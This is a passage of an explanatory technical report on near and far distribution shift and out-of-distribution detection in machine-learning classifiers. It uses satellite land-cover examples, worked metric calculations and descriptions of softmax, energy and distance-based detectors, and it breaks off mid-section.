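# Near and far distribution shift in deployed machine-learning models

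## What is distribution shift, and how do its covariate and semantic forms differ?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct answer for each input stays the same. In a semantic shift, the inputs show something absent from the training data, so none of the answers the model can give is correct. Either kind may be slight (a near shift) or large (a far shift).

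Satellite imagery offers clear cases of both. A land-cover classifier labels small satellite images as cropland, forest, river and so on. People first have to label its training images by hand, often after visiting the site. Tuia, Persello and Bruzzone (2016), in *Recent Advances in Domain Adaptation for the Classification of Remote Sensing Data*, point out that collecting new ground samples for every image is unrealistic, so operators train a classifier on some places and dates and then use it on others. This often gives poor results because the same kind of land reflects light differently when the sun angle, viewing angle, soil moisture or season changes.

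### Training and test distributions

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label. The training distribution, $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$, gives the probability of each combination of image and label in the process that produced the training data. The test distribution, $P_{\text{test}}(x,y)$, does the same for the data the model meets afterwards, including data in real use. Both split into two factors:

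$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The first factor, $P(x)$, describes how often each kind of image occurs. A collection of July images of farmland contains many green fields and no snow. The second, $P(y \mid x)$, is the labelling rule, which gives the probability of each label for a given image. For most images one label is nearly certain, but when two crops look alike from orbit, as they can, the rule might give 70% to one and 30% to the other.

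Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. Researchers disagree about how broadly to apply "OOD". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) applies it to any difference between the two joint distributions. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2021) holds that for most tasks "distribution" should refer to the labels, so a familiar class in unfamiliar lighting would not be OOD. It allows the broader sense for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps answer only on images just like its training images.

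### Covariate shift

"Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable. The standard definition, which Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, credit to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000, has two parts:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

A satellite image of a wheat field under a low sun can show covariate shift. Its pixels are darker and its shadows longer than in the training images, but "cropland" is still the right label. *Deep Learning Based Domain Adaptation Methods in Remote Sensing* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists other causes: mist over a railway station, a different ground resolution, building styles that differ between the countryside and the city, and trees that change colour because the sensor records infrared in place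 of blue. Equipment faults can also cause covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) includes blurred cameras and loosening sensor mounts among its sources.

Some papers define covariate shift without requiring $P(y \mid x)$ to stay fixed. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected definitions from earlier papers in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* and found one that required $P(y \mid x)$ to change. The ecosystem benchmark *FLUXtrapolation* (2026) uses the term for any change in $P(x)$, regardless of what happens to the labels.

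### Subpopulation shift

Sometimes nothing new arrives and only the mix changes. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks for shifts that occur in practice, describe the data as a mixture of domains, such as regions or seasons. Each domain $d$ has its own fixed distribution $P_d$ and a weight $q_d$, its share of the whole:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

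In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but in different proportions. Suppose 90% of the training images are from summer and 10% are from winter, and the classifier is right on 95% of summer images and 60% of winter ones. Its accuracy on the training mix is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If it is then deployed on equal numbers of summer and winter images, its accuracy falls to 77.5%, only because the proportion of winter images has increased.

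*Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024), a study of shift detection in satellite images, treats a change in the mix of domains as a special case of covariate shift. That holds if the labelling rule is the same in every domain. If the same pixel pattern usually means maize in one region and sunflower in another, a new mix of regions also changes the overall $P(y \mid x)$.

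Real data often combine new domains with a changed mix of familiar ones. The satellite land-use task in *WILDS* trains models on images from before a certain year and tests them on later images, so the test years are new. The regions also appear in training, but performance has to be evaluated separately for each one.

### Semantic shift

EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 labelled satellite images, has ten land-cover classes, including forest, pasture, highway and "sea or lake". Ekim and colleagues created semantic shifts by training a classifier on nine classes and testing it on the tenth, repeating this for each class. A classifier trained without the "sea or lake" class must label a picture of a lake as one of the other nine classes, so it is always wrong. Making the classifier more robust to changes in light or haze would not help. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model should not make a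 prediction in such cases.

The formal definitions of semantic shift do not agree with one another:

- Yang and colleagues write it as a change in $P(y)$, as do Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. Both have new classes in mind. Taken literally, however, the formula also covers a year in which the share of wheat fields doubles, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift when each class keeps its look.
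- Tamang and colleagues write it as a change in $P(y \mid x)$. Their examples are new classes as well, but the formula would also fit a mapping agency that raises the tree cover a plot needs to count as forest. The usual name for that is concept shift.
- Hodge and colleagues put new classes and redefined classes together under the one heading.
- *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it simply as the appearance of classes not seen in training.

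The last meaning matters most to a deployed classifier, and this report uses "semantic shift" in that sense from here on. If $C$ is the set of training classes, semantic shift occurs when $P_{\text{test}}(y \notin C) > 0$.

Whether an input is a semantic or a covariate shift depends on the classifier's labels as well as on the input. A solar farm is a semantic shift for a classifier whose classes are crops, forest and water, because it belongs to none of them. It is a covariate shift for a classifier that only separates water from land, because it is land that looks unusual. The first classifier can also face both shifts at once, as when a failing sensor photographs the solar farm. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) therefore treats the two kinds of shift as independent axes.

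### Why an unchanged labelling rule does not protect the model

A covariate shift can cause errors even though the correct rule stays the same. A model that has learned the rule should remain right, but models learn from finite samples that cover only parts of the input space.

Suppose a classifier must decide whether an image shows cropland from a single number $x$, the image's greenness on a scale from 0 to 1. The correct rule is that cropland has a greenness between 0.4 and 0.8, with bare soil below that range and forest above it. The training images come from a dry region and range from 0.1 to 0.7, so a model that labels everything above 0.4 as cropland classifies them all correctly. In a wetter region, where forests have a greenness of 0.9, the same model labels them all as cropland.

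Part of the problem is the model, since a single cut cannot express a rule that needs two. Sugiyama and colleagues, again following Shimodaira, state more generally that covariate shift matters for ordinary training only when the model is too simple to express the true rule. Otherwise, training still converges on that rule as the data grow. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the condition that the shift be suitably well behaved. Some have argued from this result that a sufficiently complex model solves the problem, but Sugiyama and colleagues answer that very complex models have a huge variance, meaning that their fit changes widely with the training sample.

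Their own remedy is to give each training example a weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{test}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

so that a type of image making up 2% of the training data and 20% of the data in use counts ten times as much. In the greenness example this fails. No training image lies above 0.7, the denominator there is zero, and there is nothing to weight. A model allowed two cuts could put the upper one anywhere from 0.7 upwards and fit the training data equally well.

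Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the definition of covariate shift fails for inputs where the training distribution puts no probability. Any value of $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$ is consistent with the training distribution there, so calling the rule "unchanged" is not well defined, and no amount of training data could confirm it. New sensors and unfamiliar landscapes can easily produce such inputs.

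Covariate shift requires $P(y \mid x)$ to stay the same, and this condition is easy to break by accident, even in regions the training data cover. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate a harmful covariate shift with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves centred on −1.5 and 1.5. In the test data the second curve moves to 0.5, which moves the best dividing line from 0 to −0.5. An input at −0.25 is therefore more likely to belong to the first class before the move and to the second after it. This means $P(y \mid x)$ has changed, so the example does not meet the definition of covariate shift.

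Light and season can do the same to land cover. Tuia and colleagues warn that a class in the new image may look the way a different class looked in the old one, which makes the training examples misleading. A dry pasture in August might have the colours that stubble had in the training images. Perhaps for this reason, satellite researchers tend to work with a looser condition. Ekim and colleagues require only that the task or the set of labels stay fixed, so they class a move from western to eastern Europe as covariate shift. The term is an idealisation in such cases, because the classes stay the same but the labelling rule stays only roughly the same.

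### How researchers score a detector

A detector gives each input a detection score, which rises as the input looks less like the training data. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm for any input that scores at or above it. To evaluate a detector, researchers run it on a set of normal (ID) inputs and a set of shifted (OOD) ones and compare the scores. Here are invented scores for five clear images like those in the training set and five hazy ones.

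| Normal image | Score | Shifted image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 0.10 | H1 | 0.25 |
| N2 | 0.20 | H2 | 0.75 |
| N3 | 0.30 | H3 | 0.80 |
| N4 | 0.40 | H4 | 0.85 |
| N5 | 0.70 | H5 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the detector catches four of the five hazy images and raises one false alarm, on N5. These counts can change with the threshold, so most papers lead with a measure that does not depend on it, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of shifted inputs caught against the share of normal inputs flagged at each threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random shifted input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

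The ten images form 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one hazy and one normal image. H1 scores higher than only N1 and N2, which gives 2 pairs. The other four hazy images each score higher than all five normal ones, which gives another 20. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives. With five images in a group, the threshold must catch all five, since four would be only 80%. The result depends on which group is treated as positive. If the shifted images are positive, the threshold must drop to 0.25 to catch H1, which also flags N3, N4 and N5 as shifted. FPR95 is then 3/5, or 60%, and measures false alarms. If the normal images are positive, the threshold must be just above 0.70 so that N5 passes as normal. One hazy image, H1, also passes, so FPR95 is 1/5, or 20%, and measures missed shifts.

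Papers use both versions, often without saying which. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) counts normal inputs as positive. The medical benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) defines shifted inputs as positive but sets its FPR95 threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found studies that cite one another but switch between the two calculations without explanation. The AUROC is the same in both versions, because swapping the groups and reversing the direction of the score leaves it unchanged.

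A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold an operator would use. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, a post-hoc detector (one added to a trained model without retraining it), on a classifier of small everyday photographs. ODIN reached an AUROC of 0.90 against pictures of house numbers, but when the threshold was set to flag 5% of normal images, it missed 51% of the house numbers. At the same threshold, it missed 4% of another set of photographs.

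## What makes a shift near or far?

Whether a shift is near or far depends on how researchers measure its size. Some go by where the data came from, and some by how closely the new classes resemble the old ones. Others use how well detectors perform, or how far apart the data lie in a neural network's feature space. These measures often give different results, so the same test set can be near in one paper and far in another.

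The terms were first used for new classes. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) describes "near OOD" data as harder to detect because they usually share both meaning and style with the training data. It credits the idea to Fort and colleagues (2021) and to Winkens and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Later papers have variously defined nearness by meaning, by style and by difficulty.

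### Data source

Ekim and colleagues define near and far shifts by how the images were produced, but their definition changed between versions of the paper. In the introduction to the first version, from December 2024, they call a change of season or region a far shift, and clouds, sensor faults and image artefacts near shifts. Later in that version, they define a near shift as any change within the same satellite source, which includes a new season. In the revised version of 2025, they keep the second definition, so changes of season or region, clouds and sensor degradation are all near shifts. A far shift requires a different satellite, a different type of sensor or another kind of imagery, such as ordinary photographs.

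An operator can apply this definition without examining the image, because each image comes with a record of which satellite took it. But the definition is a poor guide to how different the images look. Thin haze and opaque cloud are both near. Taken literally, the definition would also make Sentinel-2A and Sentinel-2B far from each other, even though these two European satellites carry the same design of camera.

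Ekim and colleagues expect near shifts to be harder to detect because the differences are subtler. All 17 of their test set-ups are near by their definition, including those with a withheld class. Yet their detector separated withheld lakes from the other classes perfectly and did little better than chance on withheld highways. Knowing that two images share a source is evidently not enough to predict how hard they are to tell apart.

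### Class meaning and image style

The obvious measure of a semantic shift's distance is how much the new class has in common with the known ones. For a classifier trained to recognize dogs, a wolf is near and a candle is far. Gabetni and colleagues define near and far this way for new classes.

Differences in meaning have no unit of measurement, however, and class names are a poor substitute for one. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found benchmarks that treat "African bush elephant" as a new class when "African elephant" is a known one. Other images contain an object from a known class that their label omits, such as a T-shirt in a picture labelled "athlete". The paper compares the problem to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. It recommends measuring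 how far an image's meaning has shifted instead of arguing over where the boundary between known and new classes lies.

In the 2022 benchmark *OpenOOD*, the near and far test sets both contain new classes, but the near sets have a familiar style and the far sets an obviously different one. For a classifier trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, one of the near sets is Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes. It counts as near because its plain background resembles that of the digits, even though clothes and digits are very different in meaning. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Valdenegro-Toro (2026), lists Fashion-MNIST as far from MNIST, in a table that cites *OpenOOD* as its basis. When he trained a network on the digits and used its uncertainty as a detection score, the AUROC against the clothes was 0.97, so they are also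 fairly easy to detect.

Every far set in *OpenOOD* changes both style and class, so a detector could score well by responding to style alone. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) separated the two effects with a collection of images that show the same objects in several styles. The classifier learned one group of objects from photographs, and detectors then had to pick out photographs of other objects, sketches of the same objects, and sketches of other objects. Photographs of new objects were the hardest to detect, followed by sketches of familiar objects and then sketches of new objects. This fits the assumption that a change of style makes new classes easier to detect. It also means that a high score on such a far set is weak evidence that a detector can recognise new classes.

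The near and far groups in *OpenOOD* both consist of new classes, so a covariate shift alone fits neither. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) give it a separate group, "covariate-shifted ID", alongside the training distribution, near-OOD and far-OOD. They want a detector to accept these images because they think a model should cope with a new style. Under their scheme, a blurred photo of a dog remains in-distribution however strong the blur.

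### Detector performance

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats "near" and "far" as equivalent to "hard" and "easy", but it does not sort all its test sets by the same rule.

For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, the near and far sets are sorted by image content. The near sets show specific objects, including bottles and apples, while the far sets show digits, textures or whole scenes. An apple is not close in meaning to an airplane or a truck, so it is near only in the loose sense that the picture shows a single main object.

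ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, has 1,000 classes, so it is hard to say which new classes resemble the known ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran detectors on each test set. They classed the two sets that were hardest for the detectors, SSB-hard and NINCO, as near and the easier ones as far. Under this rule, iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, and OpenImage-O, a set of everyday ones, are far in version 1.5, though they were outside the far group in the 2022 version.

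For ImageNet, the statement "near shifts are harder to detect" is partly true by construction, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into near and far by difficulty. They cite the large AUROC gap between the two groups as a sign that the groups really differ in difficulty, but sorting by difficulty would itself tend to produce a gap. The gap still carries some information, since detectors could have disagreed about which sets were hard, and a detector invented later could still do well on a near set. But it cannot show that resemblance to known classes makes new classes hard to detect, because nobody measured the resemblance.

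### Distance in feature space

A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its internal activations. If these numbers are treated as coordinates, every image becomes a point in feature space, and one can measure how far the new images lie from the training images. Valdenegro-Toro defines near and far by this distance. Gabetni and colleagues do the same for covariate shift in an appendix, where they write the size of the shift as

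$$\Delta_X = d\big(P_{\text{train}}(x),\, P_{\text{shift}}(x)\big)$$

with $d$ standing for any distance between distributions. The main text of their paper takes a looser view and says that near and far mostly reflect difficulty, without a strict measure behind them.

To measure $\Delta_X$, they passed ordinary ImageNet images and four altered versions of ImageNet through a vision transformer, a network that processes an image in a series of blocks. They averaged the activations over each set at the sixth block, in the middle of the network, and at the last layer, then computed the cosine distance between the averages at each point. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 when both point in the same direction.

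| Test set | Contents | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected in the same way as the originals | 0.0041 | 0.0151 |
| GenImage | The same classes, drawn by image generators | 0.0144 | 0.0744 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sketches and other renderings | 0.0366 | 0.3440 |
| ImageNet-C, mildest level | Slight noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions | 0.0710 | 0.2153 |
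| ImageNet-C, severest level | The same corruptions at full strength | 0.0735 | 0.3829 |

Gabetni and colleagues call the first two sets near and the others far. Distances in both layers fit that division, but the order within the far group differs between layers. In the middle layer, even slightly corrupted photographs are about twice as far from ImageNet as paintings and sketches. In the last layer, the paintings and sketches are farther away than all but the most severely corrupted photographs, and they are farther than those too when measured by straight-line distance instead of cosine distance.

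This may be because the layers respond to different things. Gabetni and colleagues explain that the last layers specialise in telling classes apart, while the middle ones keep more information about how the input looks. A little noise changes every pixel of an image but leaves a dog easy to recognise, whereas a rough sketch of a dog may have clean lines but lack much of what the network uses to identify dogs.

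At the middle layer, a slightly corrupted set is also, oddly, farther from ImageNet than a moderately corrupted one. The distance drops from 0.0710 at the mildest of the five corruption levels to 0.0651 at the second, and passes its starting value only at the fifth. Averaging could also hide other changes. If half the images moved one way in feature space and half moved the same distance the opposite way, the average would not change and the measured distance would be zero.

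For satellite images, Gabetni and colleagues labeled shifts as near or far without reporting any distances. They call EuroSAT-C, a copy of EuroSAT with simulated atmospheric and sensor faults, a far shift. The revised paper by Ekim and colleagues also uses EuroSAT but classifies clouds and sensor degradation as near, so the same hazy image could count as far in one paper and near in the other. Far shifts were also not always easier to detect. Four of the detection methods that Gabetni and colleagues compared did worse on EuroSAT-C than on their near set of artificially regenerated EuroSAT images.

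### Separate scales for meaning and appearance

A single distance combines changes in class with changes in appearance. In their paper on the sorites paradox, Long and colleagues built a measure that separates the two. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, which represents images and text in the same feature space.

Sentences are easy to edit, so Long and colleagues began with text. They took a description such as "a photo of a dog" and wrote two variants, one with a different object and one with a different style. They then trained a rotation of the feature space so that changing the object mainly affects the first half of the coordinates and changing the style mainly affects the second half. Since CLIP puts images in the same space, the same rotation splits the features of an image $x$ into a semantic part $x_{\text{sem}}$ and a covariate part $x_{\text{cov}}$.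 The size of each shift is the cosine distance to the closest image $z$ in the training data:

$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_{z} \operatorname{dist}(x_{\text{sem}}, z_{\text{sem}}), \qquad D_{\text{cov}}(x) = \min_{z} \operatorname{dist}(x_{\text{cov}}, z_{\text{cov}})$$

Each image gets a value on each of two scales, so one dataset can contain both near and far cases. Long and colleagues divided each scale into eight levels, sorted a large image collection into the resulting 64 groups, and ran detectors on every group with enough images.

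For most detectors, the AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest semantic level to the highest. This is better evidence that near semantic shifts are hard than the grouping in *OpenOOD v1.5*, because no detector was used to decide which images were near. The AUROC of two methods, GradNorm and RankFeat, hardly changed with the semantic level. Long and colleagues suspect that these methods rely on low-level features that CLIP does not capture.

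The covariate scale had a much weaker effect, and its direction depended on how extreme the style was. Among real photographs, a larger change in appearance made new classes slightly harder to detect for seven of the eight methods listed. When Long and colleagues repeated the test on computer-generated pictures in extreme styles, including imitation paper cut-outs, many detectors improved as the style became more extreme. Their explanation is that a moderate change of style obscures the features that reveal a new class, whereas an extreme change itself looks unusual. *OpenOOD*'s assumption that new classes are easier to detect in a new style may therefore hold only when the new style is very different.

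These scales also depend on the choice of network and the list of styles in the training sentences. Replacing CLIP with another network, or changing the list, would split the features differently.

### Confusability

Winkens and colleagues proposed the confusion log probability (CLP), a measure based on how often a classifier would mistake the new classes for the known ones even after training on examples of both.

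The first step is to train $N$ classifiers on the known and new classes together. For a test image $x$, let $p_j(k \mid x)$ be the probability that classifier $j$ gives to class $k$. The average over all the classifiers is

$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j(k \mid x)$$

Next, take a set $D$ of test images that all belong to new classes. For each one, add up the probability that went to the known classes $C$, which is all misplaced. Average this over the images and take the logarithm:

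$$\text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{k \in C} c_k(x)\right)$$

Suppose the known classes are cropland and forest and the new class is orchard. If the classifiers assign orchard images an average probability of 30% of being cropland or forest, the CLP is log 0.30, or about −1.2. If the new class is open sea and that average is only 0.1%, the CLP is about −6.9. Values closer to zero mean a nearer shift. *Contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses the CLP to measure the distance between pairs of datasets.

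The CLP replaces human judgement about meaning with a number, and it does not depend on the detector under test. But it requires labelled images of the new classes, so researchers can use it to describe a benchmark but not to assess a class that nobody expected. The result also depends on how good the classifiers are. With more training images of orchards, they would make fewer mistakes, and the measured distance to orchards would increase. The CLP has no direct meaning for a purely covariate shift, because the inputs still belong to the known classes.

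### What the classifier has learned to notice

A shift can be large by any of these measures even when the classifier cannot detect it. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the classifier's task. A classifier learns the features that separate its training classes and can ignore everything else.

In the simplest version, each of $k$ classes forms a round cloud of points with a centre $\mu_i$. The semantic difference space contains every direction that one can build from the differences between centres:

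$$S = \operatorname{span}\{\mu_1 - \mu_2,\, \dots,\, \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\}$$

All directions at right angles to $S$ form the covariate space. Long and colleagues prove that a fully trained linear classifier stops responding to the covariate space. Its outputs are therefore the same for a known class and a new class that differs from it only in those directions.

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers for each image, greenness and brightness. Cropland has its centre at (0.6, 0.5) and forest at (0.9, 0.5). The centres differ only in greenness, so $S$ is the greenness direction. A new class, artificial turf, has its centre at (0.6, 0.9). Turf is much brighter than anything in the training data, so a detector using the raw numbers would easily catch it. The classifier's outputs cannot reveal it, because turf is as green as cropland. Adding a training class that differs in brightness would fix this.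 With $k$ classes, $S$ has at most $k-1$ dimensions, so the outputs of a classifier with few classes can fail to reveal many kinds of novelty.

Long and colleagues tested the idea on dogs. They trained one network to tell 100 breeds apart and another with the same breeds merged into a single "dog" class alongside 99 other kinds of object. They then tested both networks on 26 unfamiliar breeds. Ten post-hoc detectors had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.53 with the merged class, which is close to chance, and 0.59 to 0.76 with separate breeds. The unfamiliar dogs were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the network had learned to distinguish.

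This gives a reason to reject some test cases as undetectable. An unseen dog breed is a fair test for an ImageNet classifier, which has many breeds among its classes, but not for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a single "dog" class. In the terms used here, the new breed would not be a semantic shift for the CIFAR-10 model, since "dog" is still the correct label.

Other test cases are trivial. With the network trained only on dog breeds, every post-hoc detector scored above 0.93 on objects that were not dogs. Long and colleagues argue that such objects carry no meaningful information about breed and so stand out from all the known classes. They think this explains why detectors generally score high on far test sets.

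Researchers trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, on a network's features to find trivial and undetectable cases in existing benchmarks. Unlike a normal detector, the probe sees labelled examples of the shifted images during training. Its AUROC on held-out images indicates how much of the difference between shifted and original images is present in the features.

| Test set (the network was trained on ImageNet) | Probe | Best of ten detectors |
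|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.998 | 0.979 |
| SSB-hard | 0.968 | 0.772 |
| NINCO | 0.936 | 0.852 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.665 | 0.589 |

iNaturalist is so easy that it can hardly distinguish a good detector from a very good one. On ImageNet-V2 even the probe finds little to go on, which agrees with its tiny distance in the measurements by Gabetni and colleagues. SSB-hard is the most interesting of the four. All ten detectors did worse on it than on NINCO, although the probe separated it better. Its classes are therefore hard for current detectors without being especially close to ImageNet in feature space, and a better method might catch them.

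The theory does not fit the results on pure covariate shifts well. If a trained classifier ignores changes in appearance, corrupted photographs and sketches of known classes should be nearly impossible to detect. But the probe scored 0.987 on ImageNet-C and 0.964 on ImageNet-R, and most detectors reached about 0.8 or more on both. Long and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet may bring unintended factors into the semantic difference space. They could be right, but this explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because one can attribute any unexpected detection to an unintended factor. Their proof for more complex networks needs assumptions that real training may not satisfy, such as statistically independent inputs, and they present it as a conceptual extension of the linear case.

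### Near and far for each kind of shift

The table gives examples of all four combinations of size and kind for a CIFAR-10 classifier and a land-cover classifier, with the measure in brackets.

| | Covariate shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Near** | CIFAR-10: photographs of the ten classes with slight blur (corruption strength) | CIFAR-10: a wolf, which resembles the known class "dog" (class meaning) |
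| | Satellite: the same farmland in another season, seen by the same satellite (data source) | Satellite: orchards, when the training classes include annual crops but no orchards (class meaning) |
| **Far** | CIFAR-10: the same photographs under heavy noise (corruption strength) | CIFAR-10: house numbers (class meaning) |
| | Satellite: the same farmland, seen by a different satellite with a different sensor (data source) | Satellite: open sea, when all the training classes are on land (class meaning) |

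Real examples rarely fit one category perfectly. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Calibration* uses house numbers, which differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in both style and class, as its example of covariate and concept shift together. The paper adds that the two almost always occur together in images, because heavy noise can also make an image's class unclear.

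Whether a shift is near or far depends on the measure. For a model trained to classify land in satellite images, open sea is far by meaning but near by data source if the same satellite took the picture. Farmland under snow is near by data source and could be far in feature space. From here on, "near" and "far" therefore always refer to a named measure, as in "near by data source" or "far by feature distance". Where a benchmark has its own near and far groups, the words refer to that benchmark's sorting rule.

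## How do detectors work, and why can a near shift escape them?

A post-hoc detector uses numbers that a trained classifier already produces. For each image, the classifier computes a feature vector $z$, the list of activations in its second-to-last layer. From $z$ it computes one number $f_k$, called a logit, for each of the $K$ classes, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Some detectors compute their score from the logits or probabilities, and others from the features. Either way, a shift escapes detection if the numbers the detector uses stay within the range covered by normal images, even if a person would notice the shift at once.

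### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability. Written so that it rises for unusual inputs, the score is

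$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

The score depends only on the gaps between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. It rises when the gap between the leading class and the others shrinks. An unfamiliar image whose features happen to favour one class gets a low score and passes as normal.

Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average. The AUROC for distinguishing noise from real digits was still 0.90, because real digits usually got an even higher probability. Inputs closer to the training data were harder to distinguish from it. For a part-of-speech labeling program trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for weblogs, which are closer to newspapers in style.

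Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the largest probability with a quantity called the energy:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

$T$ is a constant, taken as 1 from here on. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is roughly minus that logit, so it rises when the largest logits fall. The two scores are related by

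$$\log \max_k p_k(x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x)$$

Normal images tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit than shifted images. The softmax score in effect adds the two, which cancels much of the difference between normal and shifted images.

Here are invented logits for a classifier with the classes cropland, pasture and forest.

| Image | Logits | Largest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
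| Typical cropland | 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | −10.0 |
| Greenhouses (a new class) | 5, −3, −4 | 0.9995 | −5.0 |
| A plot that is half cropland, half pasture | 9, 9, 1 | 0.50 | −9.7 |

The softmax score flags the mixed plot and passes the greenhouses, while the energy score flags the greenhouses and passes the mixed plot. Liu and colleagues report a real pair of images much like the top two rows. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had nearly the same top probability (1.0 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

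The advantage was less clear over the full set of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the share of house numbers wrongly accepted fell from 48% to 36%, but the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.92 to 0.91.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy follows the probability density of the inputs, so that rare inputs have high energy. Training encourages this but does not enforce it, because the usual training loss depends only on the class probabilities. If every logit for an image rises by 5, the loss stays the same but the energy drops by 5. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant diseases, cautions that the energy gap may not be optimal in a model trained without OOD examples.

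### Scores from distances between features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of a class, in units of how much the training features normally vary. Its use in this field goes back to a 2018 paper by Kimin Lee and colleagues. The detector computes the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all of them, which records how features vary around their class means. The score is the squared distance to the closest class:

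$$\text{MD}_k(z) = (z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_k), \qquad s_{\text{MD}}(x) = \min_k \text{MD}_k(z)$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input 2 units from the class mean along the first feature scores $(2/2)^2 = 1$, which is ordinary. An input 2 units away along the second scores $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$. The score therefore reacts most to changes in directions where the training images hardly vary. A change in a direction where they already vary, such as slightly greener fields when the training images include many shades of green, barely changes the score.

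Lee's version took a weighted sum of distances from several layers of the network, with the weights tuned on examples of shifted inputs. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) left this step out because it biases a detector towards the shifts in those examples. An operator may also have no such examples.

Nearest-neighbour detectors drop the assumption that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud. They store the features of the training images and measure the distance from a new image to the closest ones. One version takes the average over the $k$ nearest:

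$$s_{\text{NN}}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert z - z_{(i)} \rVert$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th closest training feature vector. The score rises when an input lands where there are few training images.

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances can disagree. Suppose one feature of cropland lies between −4 and −2 in winter training images and between 2 and 4 in summer ones, with a class mean of 0. An image at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible, but a nearest-neighbour detector could flag it because every training image is at least 2 units away.

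### Subtracting what all the classes share

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, looked into why the Mahalanobis distance does poorly on new classes that resemble the known ones. They split the distance into separate directions in feature space:

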